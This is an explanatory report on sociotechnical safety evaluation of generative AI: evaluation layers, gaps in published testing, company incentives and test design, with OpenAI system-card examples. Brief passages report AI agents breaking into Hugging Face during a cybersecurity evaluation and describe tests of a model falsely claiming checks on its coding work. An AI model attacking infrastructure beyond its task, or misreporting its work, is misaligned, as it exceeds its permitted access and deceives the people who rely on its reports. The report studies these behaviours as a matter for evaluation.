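# Putting sociotechnical safety evaluation into practice inside AI companies

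## What sociotechnical evaluation adds to testing a model

Sociotechnical safety evaluation tests an AI system together with the people who use it, the setting in which they use it, and its wider effects. Most AI safety testing is narrower. A company sends its model a fixed set of prompts, and people or software score the answers. The company learns something about the answers from the score, but not whether anyone comes to harm, because harm also depends on who reads an answer, what they wanted it for, and what could stop them from acting on it.

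Suppose a chatbot gets the dose of a medicine wrong in two out of a hundred test questions. A pharmacist who looks up every dose in a handbook will probably catch both errors, but a parent with a feverish child at three in the morning may not. The danger therefore depends on who is using the model and how, even though the model and its score are the same.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) defines evaluation as measuring an AI system's performance or impact. A safety evaluation measures risks of harm, or harm that has already happened. Some of this work is open-ended probing. In the rest, the evaluator picks a risk, defines it in measurable terms, measures it, and judges the result against a standard such as "safe enough".

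Operationalisation means turning a broad concern into something measurable. Validity is the degree to which a test supports the conclusions people draw from it. Careless operationalisation undermines validity, as Blodgett and colleagues showed in 2021 for a test of harmful stereotyping. The test scored language models on associations between pairs of words, but some pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", were harmless.

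### Three layers

Weidinger and colleagues sort safety evaluations into three layers, according to what the evaluator examines. Each layer outward brings in more context.

| Layer | What the evaluator examines | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | What a model or its components (training data and filters included) do in isolation | Benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with a set way of scoring; human ratings of outputs; red teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a system fail or produce harmful output |
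| Human interaction evaluation | What happens to people when they use the system | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of real use |
| Systemic impact evaluation | Effects on institutions, the economy, society or the environment | Pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations |

A human interaction evaluation studies the participants' own experience or behaviour, so a test can involve people without being one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of Google's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, in which domain experts judged whether Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions. This work belongs at the capability layer because the experts only rated the models' answers, which could not show whether a person with the model would get further towards a weapon than a person without it. Some researchers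 have proposed using AI to simulate the participants in human interaction evaluations, but in 2023 Weidinger and colleagues thought the method too immature to rely on.

### Misinformation, layer by layer

At the capability layer, evaluators usually measure factual accuracy as a proxy for misinformation. They compare a model's statements with Wikipedia or a database of facts, or they run TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives false answers it learned from human writing.

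The accuracy of an output is a weak guide to whether it will make people believe something false. A fabricated video of a cat scuba diving is inaccurate but will fool almost nobody. People can be misled by a genuine photograph if it is presented as proof of a false claim, which Weidinger and colleagues describe as a common form of audiovisual misinformation. Evaluators therefore also try to measure how believable an output is, for instance with automatic scores of how closely generated images resemble real ones. Critics have found that these scores correlate poorly with perceived quality.

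At the human interaction layer, evaluators can measure belief by asking participants to tell real items from synthetic ones, or to report their views after seeing synthetic content. The results vary from person to person. Lovato and colleagues found in 2023 that people are better at spotting a deepfake, a fabricated video of a person, when the person in it matches their own demographic group. Safeguards also need testing with people. Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that warning labels on some content can make the unlabelled content seem more accurate. An engineer who checks only that the label appears will miss this effect. Weidinger and colleagues, who cite both findings, want researchers to test the labelling effect again on generative AI.

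An AI system can also affect people who do not use it, known as affected non-users. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market dipped briefly. An investor who sold during the dip may never have used an image generator, in which case a study of users would not have included them. In systemic impact evaluation, researchers look for this kind of harm by tracking a population's trust in the media or measuring how much synthetic content has entered public sources. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2023) compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with more and less access to a generative AI system, to find out how the system was affecting the stock of knowledge that people write for each other.

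The three kinds of result can conflict. A new model could make fewer factual errors than the old one and still mislead more people, if its more fluent prose makes the remaining errors easier to believe or its users stop checking its answers. A company that ran only the accuracy benchmark would record just the improvement in accuracy.

### Parts that work, and harm all the same

The reasoning comes from system safety, a branch of safety engineering. Weidinger and colleagues rely on the engineer Nancy Leveson's account of it. An older approach developed in industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly constrained processes. Engineers worked out how each component or step could fail on its own, then treated the sum of those assessments as an assessment of the whole. This stops working once software and people interact freely, because harm can then arise from interactions between parts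 that each work as designed. In the case of the warning label, the detector flags what it recognises, the label displays properly, and the reader understands it, but the reader comes away believing more of the unlabelled content.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) use the same tradition to describe a chain from measurement to harm. An attribute is an observable property of a system or component, a hazard is a condition in which an attribute has left its expected range, and harm is the adverse experience that may follow for people. They examined 791 measures of adherence to AI ethics principles, drawn from 257 computing papers, and found that most of them assess things far from harm in this chain. Some 57.3% target the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% the interaction between user and output (a measure can have more than one target). The last figure overstates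 how many measures come close to harm, because 81 of the 201 interaction measures concern trust, and a person can trust a system that is harming them. Only 26.9% of the 791 measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result.

Their most striking finding is that they saw no case in which anyone had empirically traced a component-level measurement to a harm that users experienced. This finding is limited because the corpus consists of academic papers, not company test suites, and a link that nobody has demonstrated may still exist. Capability tests can also rule out some harms more easily than user studies can, since no user will get a dangerous recipe from a model that really cannot produce it. Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation critical but insufficient. A good score becomes misleading when a company treats it as evidence of how the model affects people.

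### Neither a ranking nor a sequence

Work at every layer, whether it concerns the model, its users or society, can begin before a product exists. Evaluators can inspect training data, run experiments on the psychology of over-trust, and study what comparable technologies did to the labour market. Weidinger and colleagues reject the idea that the layers are stages to be completed in that order, and they do not rank them by importance.

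Their misinformation case shows a limit to this, though. A company can forecast an effect on public trust before release, but it can only measure the effect once enough people have used the system for long enough. Work at all the layers can start at the same time, but some of the evidence will arrive later than the rest.

Evaluations of capability, human interaction and systemic impact also overlap. Red teaming normally tests capability, but if the evaluator records how much trouble the tester had in getting harmful output, the same session yields a finding about human interaction. The opinions of the people who rate a model's outputs also shape the model itself when developers train on those ratings. Weidinger and colleagues give the main responsibility for evaluating capability to the model developer (the organisation that trains the model), for human interaction to the application developer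 (the organisation that builds a product on it, often the same company), and for systemic impact to governments and other outsiders.

### The count in 2024

In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) set out to find how much of this testing existed. They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, combining the names of risks with the names of major models. They also followed citations, took submissions through a public form, and read system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards. They found more than 200 evaluations that dated from between January 2018 and 15 December 2023 and whose publications reported results on a generative AI system.

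*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) puts 85.6% of evaluations at the capability layer, 9.1% at human interaction and 5.3% at systemic impact. These figures come from an earlier version of the review, with a cut-off in October 2023. With two more months of material, Rauh and colleagues still found few evaluations outside the capability layer and named this the context gap.

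They also found a modality gap, meaning that the tests neglected some media. Most assessed only text. Four publicly documented evaluations targeted audio and none targeted video, although systems that generated convincing speech and music already existed.

The risk coverage gap was widest for threats to human autonomy, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Coverage was also narrow in areas with more evaluations. Of the review's 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms, 23% measure bias through associations between binary gender and occupation. This is partly because developers reused two benchmarks, Winogender and Winobias, as general tests of social bias, although researchers had built them for the narrow problem of working out which person a pronoun refers to. Evaluations rarely covered age, religion, disability or class.

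These figures count evaluations published in English, regardless of quality, and do not show how much of each kind of testing companies do. Weidinger and colleagues note that firms seldom disclose any risk-related user testing they do, so the 9.1% may understate companies' interaction testing. However, a developer can rerun a benchmark daily during training but will rarely repeat an experiment with human participants, so a count of every test performed would probably include an even larger share of capability tests.

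Rauh and colleagues attribute this imbalance to habit, since AI practitioners know and like automated benchmarks, and to access, since outsiders can query a model's outputs but usually cannot inspect its filters or training data. Studies involving human data were also uncommon in the field, making up about 9% of papers at AAAI and NeurIPS, two leading AI conferences, from 2021 to 2023, according to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024). Some of the neglected risks are also harder to measure. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) observes that dependence and autonomy concern a relationship and often develop over time, so a single question with a correct answer will not capture them.

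This describes the position in 2024, on evidence from 2023. A newer count on the same three layers may exist, but the 2025 paper by Rismani and colleagues is not one, because it stopped collecting papers in February 2024. More recent work suggests that the pattern has lasted. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) still describes most safety evaluations as tests of isolated prompts and responses, though this is a judgement, not a count. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) identifies a problem within the capability layer, based on an audit which found that a model's output changes with the modality and with access to web search. A benchmark that scores only accuracy, through the API, can therefore miss how the deployed product behaves, even leaving aside how people use it.

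### Four conditions for evaluation to matter

Weidinger and colleagues set four conditions for evaluation to make a difference. The most obvious is that tests exist for the relevant risks, but more tests alone would not be enough.

Developers must also run the tests regularly, from the planning of a system until well after its release. Early results can still change the design, though they are less accurate than later ones, which arrive when changes are expensive. But frequent testing runs into Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people work to improve it. Weidinger and colleagues therefore distinguish a development evaluation, which the building team runs repeatedly to improve the model, from an assurance evaluation, which the company withholds from that team and uses to judge whether the system is safe enough. This requires some separation between the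 people who build the system and those who evaluate it.

Evaluation results must influence the company's decisions. They have to reach decision-makers in time, and the company has to pay for the staff and computing power needed to produce them. One way to give the results this influence is a release gate, which requires a named person or body to approve a launch. Without a gate or something similar, the company can launch a product without acting on a worrying result.

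Evaluation must become more standardised and more independent. Weidinger and colleagues want both first-party evaluation, done by the developer, and third-party evaluation, done by an independent body. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws a similar lesson from transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals, and calls for established evaluation institutions and metrics that apply to real-world performance.

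The conditions conflict more than the list suggests. A year-long study of how one hospital uses a system is much harder to standardise and repeat than a benchmark that can be run cheaply every week. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between an evaluation's cost and its realism. A company that aims for "regular" and "standardised" evaluation will gradually return to testing mostly at the capability layer unless it sets aside money and time for the slower work.

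## Which evaluations get done before release, and why

A company preparing a release could run far more tests than it has the staff or time for, so it has to choose. Interviews with developers suggest that companies tend to run a test when customers will ask about the result, a bad result would embarrass the company, or a law requires it. Companies are also much more likely to run a test if it already exists and costs little to run. None of these reasons directly concerns how much harm the test could uncover.

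Suppose a company is choosing between two tests for a new chatbot. The first sends the model ten thousand provocative prompts and uses software to flag abusive replies. This test already exists and runs overnight, and everyone can imagine screenshots of abusive replies circulating if the company skips it. The second would follow several hundred people for two months to see whether they come to depend on the chatbot. The company would have to design the study and recruit and pay participants. No customer has asked for it, and the results might arrive after the launch. The company will probably run the first test, even if its staff think dependence is the more serious problem.

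### What developers publish

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied how much developers disclose about the social impact of their models. It covered the material that accompanied 186 model releases, such as technical reports, system cards and blog posts, and 248 sources that appeared later. Outsiders wrote 211 of the later sources, and developers wrote 17 about their own models. In the other 20, developers tested their own model alongside those of other companies.

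Sixteen volunteers scored the reports from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of social impact. A report scored 0 for an impact it did not evaluate, 1 for a vague statement that the developer checks for it, 2 for a benchmark result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail for a reader to understand the result and put it in context. Pairs of volunteers independently scored 390 items and gave the same score to 85.4% of them. The scores measure how much a developer explains, so a badly chosen benchmark could still earn a 3.

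The table shows how many of the 186 release reports scored at least 1 on each subject, and how many outside evaluations the dataset contains. One outside source can supply many evaluations, because it may test many models.

| Kind of social impact | Release reports scoring at least 1 | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content (such as hate speech and violent or culturally offensive material) | 50% | 1,388 |
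| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy and data protection | 17% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 8% | 0 |

Scores in the two cost categories overstate how much developers disclosed, since a developer could earn a 1 just by naming the hardware it used. The worst result is in the last row, where only 15 of 186 release reports (8.06%) included anything on the labour behind data and content moderation, and no outsider had supplied the missing information. Outsiders can test a model's answers for bias on their own, but they can't find out what a labelling contractor pays its staff unless someone tells them.

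First-party reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party reports scored 2.64. The gap is real but smaller than it appears, because only the first-party average counts missing evaluations as zeros. A developer that publishes nothing about privacy gets a 0 for privacy, while an outsider who never tests a model's privacy gets no entry at all. About two-thirds of the entries for release reports are zeros. Without them, the figures in the paper imply an average of roughly 1.7, which removes about half of the gap.

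The 0.77 also appears to include reports that developers published after release, which are fewer but more detailed. The release reports alone average about 0.56, which better reflects what a customer can read on launch day. At release, academic projects score somewhat higher (0.77, by coincidence) than companies and non-profits (0.56 each), though the sample included only eight academic models. Government developers score lower (0.36).

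Reuel and colleagues ran a regression to check whether the difference between developers and outsiders remains after accounting for the type of organisation, its country and the year. It does for six of the seven subjects. They write that it holds for all seven, but their estimate for moderation labour is close to zero and very uncertain, as expected when there are no outside evaluations to compare. The regression also seems to use the same entries as the averages, including the zeros, so it too fails to separate how detailed the reporting is from whether there is any.

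Reporting has become less detailed over time. The average score for environmental cost fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later, partly recovered during 2024, and was 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The average for bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. Some of this could reflect a change in which companies were releasing models, since the early quarters contain only a handful of models each. But reporting also declined within individual companies. Meta described its bias evaluations well for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reporting by Google and Anthropic declined in a similar way.

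The final quarter in the data partly breaks the pattern. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, the overall average rose from 0.28 to 0.66, and the average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09. The averages for sensitive content and privacy also rose, while the average for environmental cost kept falling and the average for moderation labour stayed at zero. The quarter contains 11 models, so a few thorough reports could account for the rise.

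### Why abusive output gets tested

To explain these numbers, the researchers held ten interviews, starting in September 2025. Only five of the interviewees worked at companies; two worked at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and referrals. The interview guide called for showing interviewees the charts before asking why the trends were occurring, so their answers are informed commentary on results they had just seen.

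Someone who works on model design at a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another company employee said that firms test so that they know what risks they are taking on and can decide whether to accept them, though this still leaves each firm to set its own limit on tolerable risk.

Nearly all of these considerations favor evaluating sensitive content. A university researcher said that companies worry about their reputation and have long treated toxic output as a standard corporate risk, whereas bias and unequal performance seem less likely to embarrass them. Tools also help. An employee of a start-up said that people know more about sensitive content than about the other categories, and that it is easier to define and measure once the evaluator chooses a particular cultural background.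 Concern about reputation creates demand for tests, and each new test makes the next one easier to run.

Bias used to have some of the same advantages. The model designer said that their company still considers it "to a reasonable extent" but plays it down in the current political climate. If that is typical, concern for reputation can lead companies to drop a subject from their evaluations as well as to add one. The same bias test that once made a company look responsible may now make it look partisan, even though the underlying problem has not changed.

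The university researcher gave a different explanation, saying that bias depends heavily on context and that no evaluations for it exist. The second claim isn't literally true, because the dataset contains 465 outside evaluations of bias. The researcher probably meant that few of them suit any particular product. A company can easily run a benchmark about gender and occupations, but will learn little from it about whether its tutoring app patronises children who write in a regional dialect.

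Environmental impact is the clearest case of a subject that lost priority. An employee who develops evaluations at a company called it "a touchy subject" and said that firms would rather publish nothing than look bad. Emissions from a training run are also hard to measure, because they depend on where the data centre is, and some providers of computing power will not reveal that. But reports on the subject were far more detailed in 2022, and nobody has suggested that measurement was easier then, so firms' wish to avoid looking bad is a better explanation for the decline than the difficulty of measurement.

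For privacy and moderation labour, the difficulty of evaluation explains more. Reuel and colleagues found that these subjects lack reliable methods, and a company evaluator said that designing new ones was extremely time-consuming. A non-profit interviewee said that they had too few researchers. A small evaluation team will tend to use tests that somebody else has already built, so the existing tests strongly influence which evaluations the next company runs.

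### Rewards for papers and launches

The same pressures operate between teams inside companies. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies (11 researchers, 9 analysts or advisers, 8 managers and 2 engineers) about how they assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning. According to these interviewees, companies reward research teams for publishing papers and product teams for launching products and features, and risk assessment can slow down both.

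One research scientist said that product teams typically agree a proposed assessment would be nice to have, but that the work does not count towards how the company measures the team or its members. An ethics analyst said the work brings in no revenue and can delay a launch. Participants from four of the six companies said their employer had a formal ethics review team or programme. But such a programme may not change much if product teams can choose whether to take part.

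This split in rewards could help explain why so many published measures never become routine tests. A researcher gets credit for inventing a measure of over-reliance on a chatbot, for example, but much less for maintaining it through the next five releases. The product team would have to run the test at each release but has no reason to adopt one that might delay a launch, so the test can go unused even if nobody opposes it. This is an inference from the interviews, which did not follow any particular measure from publication to use.

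The interviews also show why testing for social risks takes so much work. Engineers already run functional tests, such as accuracy tests, as part of ordinary software development. Tests for social risks are additional, and one engineer said they had to be created from scratch for every project. A research manager described having about a month to create a dataset for adversarial testing. The team had to think of all the keywords that might cause trouble, so the dataset reflected whatever occurred to them that month. Another researcher pointed out that companies need data identifying social groups to find out whether a harm falls mainly on some of them, and that such data are often hard to collect.

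Rismani and colleagues interviewed participants between June and August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and most of them worked at large multinationals. Companies have built a lot of safety infrastructure since then, but the model designer in the 2025 interviews described much the same incentives, and the later study contains no evidence that a research paper or a launch has become less rewarding.

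### What an empty entry can mean

Like the count by Rauh and colleagues, the table above covers only the tests that developers publish. The remark about the environment being a touchy subject is about publication. A developer that trains a large model normally knows which chips it used and for how long, so a missing energy figure probably means the company chose not to work it out in public. The model designer's remark that evaluations run only when there is a business or legal reason is about testing itself. For bias, the two seem to be mixed, with developers doing some testing but having little desire to talk about it.

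When a company publishes evaluation results long after a model's release, it is hard to tell whether the evaluation was done before release. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 became available a year and a half after the model. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and for Mistral Large took between about half a year and a year and a half. In each case, the company might have done the work before release and withheld the results, or started only afterwards. Either way, customers choosing a model at launch didn't have the results.

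The interviewers' guide includes a question about whether the organisation runs evaluations that it does not report, and if so why. The published results don't include a count of the answers, and a count from only ten interviewees would be weak evidence. To find out how common this is, someone with access to companies' internal test logs would have to compare them with the corresponding system cards.

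The study also leaves out most of what sociotechnical evaluation is for. Reuel and colleagues deliberately restricted themselves to things that a developer can assess without knowing how people will use the model, which excluded trust, inequality, the concentration of authority and other effects on people and society. The low scores therefore show that developers report little even on subjects that require no study of users, but not that developers neglect such studies. Reporting on the harder subjects is unlikely to be better, though a company that cares mostly about its own product could conceivably study its users closely and publish nothing about electricity use.

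Tests for severe misuse are missing for a similar reason. The researchers found joint evaluations with outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, but excluded them because they dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. A company could therefore score close to zero in this study even if it had spent months testing whether its model helps people make weapons.

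### How emotional reliance got onto OpenAI's list

Mental and emotional distress went from a neglected subject to a regular one in OpenAI's system cards within about a year. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still working on better benchmarks for the subject. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October and published the new results on 27 October in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI estimated that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

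The addendum introduced one test set for emotional reliance and another for mental health. The emotional reliance test checked whether the model's responses broke OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. A language model graded the responses. OpenAI compared the 15 August and 3 October versions of its default model, so the results were for a product the public had already been using.

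Reputational and legal risks had grown in the meantime. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, in exchanges that reportedly went on for months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The lawsuit fits the pattern the interviewees described, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had already said at the launch of GPT-5 that it was working on the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* presents the update as the product of work with clinicians on psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance.

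By September 2026 these subjects were part of the launch documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day the company began releasing its new flagship model, includes results on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI now uses simulated users who try to draw the model into bad behaviour over a long conversation, with each reply affecting what the simulated user says next. Its standard tests score only the model's final response, while the new ones check every response and measure the share that complies with OpenAI's policies. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas.

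A separate set of tests for users under 18 covers six categories, including emotional reliance. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra improved on its predecessor in all six categories, most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

Testing this subject before release is progress, and the longer conversations better match a problem that develops over time. But these are still capability evaluations, which score the model's messages to a simulated user. They cannot show whether a lonely person who talks to Astra every evening sees less of their friends after three months. OpenAI also built the tests around cases that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The results show that Astra does better than GPT-5.6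 Sol, but not how often either model goes wrong in practice.

Scoring by message can also understate the risk to people who have long conversations. A model that complies with the policy in 99% of its messages would, on average, violate it about once in a conversation with a hundred replies, and the people who have such long conversations may well be the ones most at risk of becoming dependent. Scoring by conversation or by user would better measure how often they encounter violations.

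Manipulation is harder to compare because it is easy to confuse with deception. The Astra card has two tests under the heading of deceptive interactions with users. One measures how often the model misrepresents its work on coding tasks, for example by claiming checks it did not do. The other removes the model's search tool and measures how often the model fails to mention that the tool is missing. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. These tests matter for anyone who relies on the model's account of its own work, but they do not measure whether a conversation leads users to believe or do something against their interests. A model could do that without saying anything false.

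The card also shows that a company can change its tests for reasons that have little to do with customers. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, the company added a test of whether a model attacks nearby infrastructure instead of solving its assigned problem. Technical incidents like this leave logs, and engineers can turn them into a test within weeks, but a slow increase in dependence among users leaves no record that is as easy to use.

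### Whether severe risks should come first

The Astra card opens with a seven-point summary of the most important safety facts about the launch. Cybersecurity comes first, followed by resistance to attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, the model's alignment, and the monitoring of its behaviour. The last point covers safety in higher-risk conversations and for users under 18, but the summary does not mention emotional reliance by name.

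OpenAI also handles testing differently for the two kinds of risk. For severe risks, it sets thresholds in advance under its Preparedness Framework. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, for instance, the threshold associated with "High" capability is 31%, and GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family, scored 50.6%. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Sol as highly capable in biology and chemistry and applies the corresponding safeguards. The framework also determines which further tests a model needs. GPT-6 Luna, a third model, did not have to take the tests for the next threshold up because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for "High". For mental health and emotional reliance, OpenAI reports an improvement over the previous model but names no required score.

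There is a good case for this ordering. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. If a company releases such a model without safeguards, one group of attackers could harm a very large number of people, and the company cannot undo the attacks, so it needs the evidence before release. A company can watch for more ordinary harms after release and correct them, as OpenAI did when it updated ChatGPT in October 2025. Capability tests are also most useful for severe misuse, because they can rule out some dangers.

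The weak point is the assumption that the company will notice ordinary harms. Participants in the 2022 interviews said there was no rigorous way to identify social risks after launch unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them. Relying on reports may work for an abusive reply, which is obvious to the person who receives it, but someone who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot may not see this as a problem, let alone report it. A company that measured nothing before launch also has no baseline for detecting changes.

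The number of people affected also matters. If a product with 100 million users seriously harms one in ten thousand of them each year, that is 10,000 people, which would count as a catastrophe if it happened in one place on one day. A ranking by severity alone would put this harm near the bottom, because each case looks small beside a cyberattack on a power grid. A ranking by expected harm might put it much higher, but to calculate expected harm, a company needs some idea of how often the harm occurs, which requires the measurements it has postponed. A researcher described a version of this problem to Rismani and colleagues, saying that for some serious concerns nobody could tell whether the probability was 10% or 90%.

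On balance, severe misuse should come first in pre-release evaluation, because it is the harm that would be worst to discover after release. That priority does not justify skipping evaluations of other harms entirely. The Astra card suggests that a company can do both, at least when users are simulated and grading is automatic. Slow studies with real participants are more likely to be skipped, because they have no threshold to meet and, in most cases, no customer is asking for them.

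## Building tests that include people and their circumstances

A company that wants to know how its product affects people has to turn a general worry into a test. It names the harm, states who could suffer it and how, chooses a measure and a method, decides in advance what result would matter, and records what the test cannot show. Teams with a deadline often skip the first steps and start with a measure somebody else built, as developers did when they used Winogender and WinoBias to test for social bias.

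### Naming the harm and who could suffer it

"Mental health" is too broad to measure. Suppose a company offers a general-purpose assistant to the public, and some users write to it in acute distress. The company could define one harm as a reply that makes such a user less likely to get help. A kindly worded reply could still count as a failure, because this definition concerns what the user does next.

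The company then works out how the harm could happen. A user may say plainly how they feel in the first message, or only hint at it an hour into a conversation about rent. The assistant may miss the hint, or notice it but give the number of a crisis line in another country. It may also give a good answer that reads so much like a form letter that the user stops engaging. Each of these failures needs its own test. Some people at risk never use the assistant themselves, such as a friend whom a user wants to help. Clinicians and people who have been through a crisis will know of ways harm can happen that engineers miss, so the company should consult them before it settles the definition.

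In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), who work at Microsoft, recommend writing down this chain for the product as people will use it. One of their examples is software that writes up a doctor's consultations. The text can be fluent while the saved record contains a wrong dose or leaves out the word "not". An evaluator who scores only fluency will miss the error, which causes harm when the next doctor reads the record.

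With the harm and its routes written down, the company can choose a measure at each layer. The entries below are invented.

| Layer | Measure | Method | Result that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Share of conversations in which the assistant misses distress or replies unsafely | 1,000 scripted conversations, with clinicians checking the software's grades | One confirmed unsafe reply |
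| Human interaction evaluation | Whether people who have used the assistant would turn to someone for help | Randomised experiment with volunteers who are not in crisis | A drop of 0.2 standard deviations or more |
| Systemic impact evaluation | Number of people contacting crisis services | Release in some regions before others | A fall that the other regions do not share |

The company should fill in the last column before anyone sees the data, because a team with a launch date and an ambiguous result can nearly always find a reason to call the result acceptable. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues reviewed published measures and found that researchers often skip this step too.

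The evidence a company needs depends on the decision it is making. Palia and colleagues point out that one confirmed severe failure can justify a fix even if nobody knows how often it occurs. To choose between two versions of a product, a company needs to run the same tests on both, and to launch one it needs evidence about the intended users and the safeguards around them. If nobody can defend a particular threshold, Palia and colleagues would rather the company admit this than use whatever score it happened to get as the threshold.

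### Validity

Weidinger and colleagues describe two ways a test can lack validity. It lacks internal validity if it captures only part of the harm, and external validity if its result holds for the cases in the test but not for new ones.

The invented company could easily run into both problems. Its grading software might mark a reply as safe whenever it contains the number of a crisis line. As the building team works to improve the score, the assistant starts adding the number to its reply to every sad message. The test then lacks internal validity, because the score is perfect even though users who have seen the same paragraph five times have stopped reading it. If clinicians wrote all the scripts in English, with characters who say plainly how they feel, the company also learns little about people who hint at their feelings or write in Polish.

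Measures further from the model can be ambiguous. A fall in calls to crisis services could mean that the assistant discouraged people from calling, or that it helped them enough that they no longer needed to. The company needs a second measure, such as a survey about where people sought help, to tell which happened. Weidinger and colleagues generally recommend this kind of cross-check, because if two measures of the same harm give conflicting results, they must be based on different definitions of it. They also warn against merging many results into one score, because that makes invalid items harder to notice.

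Companies can also improve their tests by monitoring how their products are used. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* gives the example of AI-generated code that works but is often misunderstood and misapplied by users. A company that noticed this could test how easy the code is to read, in addition to testing whether it runs.

### Realism and its price

Ecological validity is how well a study's conclusions apply to the real situation. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) divides it into two kinds of realism. Context realism is how closely the test resembles the situation where people will use the system. Human requirement realism is how well the measure reflects what those people need from it.

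Their example is a model that summarises someone's emails and chats to help them write their next message. People need the summary to cover the important points, be easy to understand, and help them decide what to write. A standard benchmark compares the model's summary with a reference, such as the preview sentence that a journalist wrote for a news article. This is cheap, but low on both kinds of realism. Paid raters who score a summary for fluency and coherence come closer to what readers want, but they cannot judge whether it helps anyone reply, because they don't know what the reader was about to do. A study of people handling their own messages could show whether the summary helps, but it would take much more time and money and inconvenience the participants more.

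Liao and Xiao accept methods that need few resources in early development, when the aim is to discard poor designs and catch problems quickly, and for a first academic paper on a new algorithm. They think it would be irresponsible for an organisation to rely only on such methods when it makes a model widely available.

They also propose working backwards from real use. Researchers first study people using the product to find out what matters to them, then build a rating scheme that approximates those findings, and finally an automatic test that approximates the ratings. They check each cheaper method against the more expensive one it approximates. One expensive study could then support many cheap tests, so a company would not have to choose permanently between realism and low cost. But the study becomes a weaker basis for those tests as the product and its users change, so the company would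 have to repeat it from time to time.

Realism also reduces precision. In a natural setting, the evaluator gives up control over what people do, and the findings may not carry over to other settings. No company should randomly assign people in crisis to a version of the assistant that it believes is worse, so the experiment in the table uses volunteers who are not in crisis. This makes the experiment safer but somewhat less realistic, and the company should say so when it reports the result.

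### What 1,000 passed tests leave open

The figures in this example are invented too. The assistant has 10 million weekly users, of whom 0.2%, or 20,000, are in acute distress. It passes all 1,000 scripted conversations.

An assistant can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails in a share *p* of such conversations, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound, which is the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a perfect score, is the *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. That is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 tests, the upper bound is 0.3%.

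If each of the 20,000 people has one conversation that week, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 60 failures. A perfect test score is therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to 60 failures a week. To lower that upper limit to one failure a week, the company would need to run 60,000 tests without a failure.

The calculation also favors the company because it assumes that the scripts match real conversations and that every test is independent. Companies often produce a large test set by rewording a small number of scenarios. If the 1,000 conversations were 50 scenarios in 20 wordings each, and the assistant handled all wordings of a scenario alike, the company would in effect have run only 50 tests. The upper bound would then be about 6%, or up to 1,200 failures a week. That weekly maximum would be higher if each person had more conversations.

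Red teamers look for the inputs most likely to break a system, so a failure in 10% of their attempts doesn't mean that 10% of ordinary users will encounter one. Palia and colleagues distinguish finding a failure from estimating its prevalence. To estimate prevalence, a company must know which conversations its tests represent and how often people have them.

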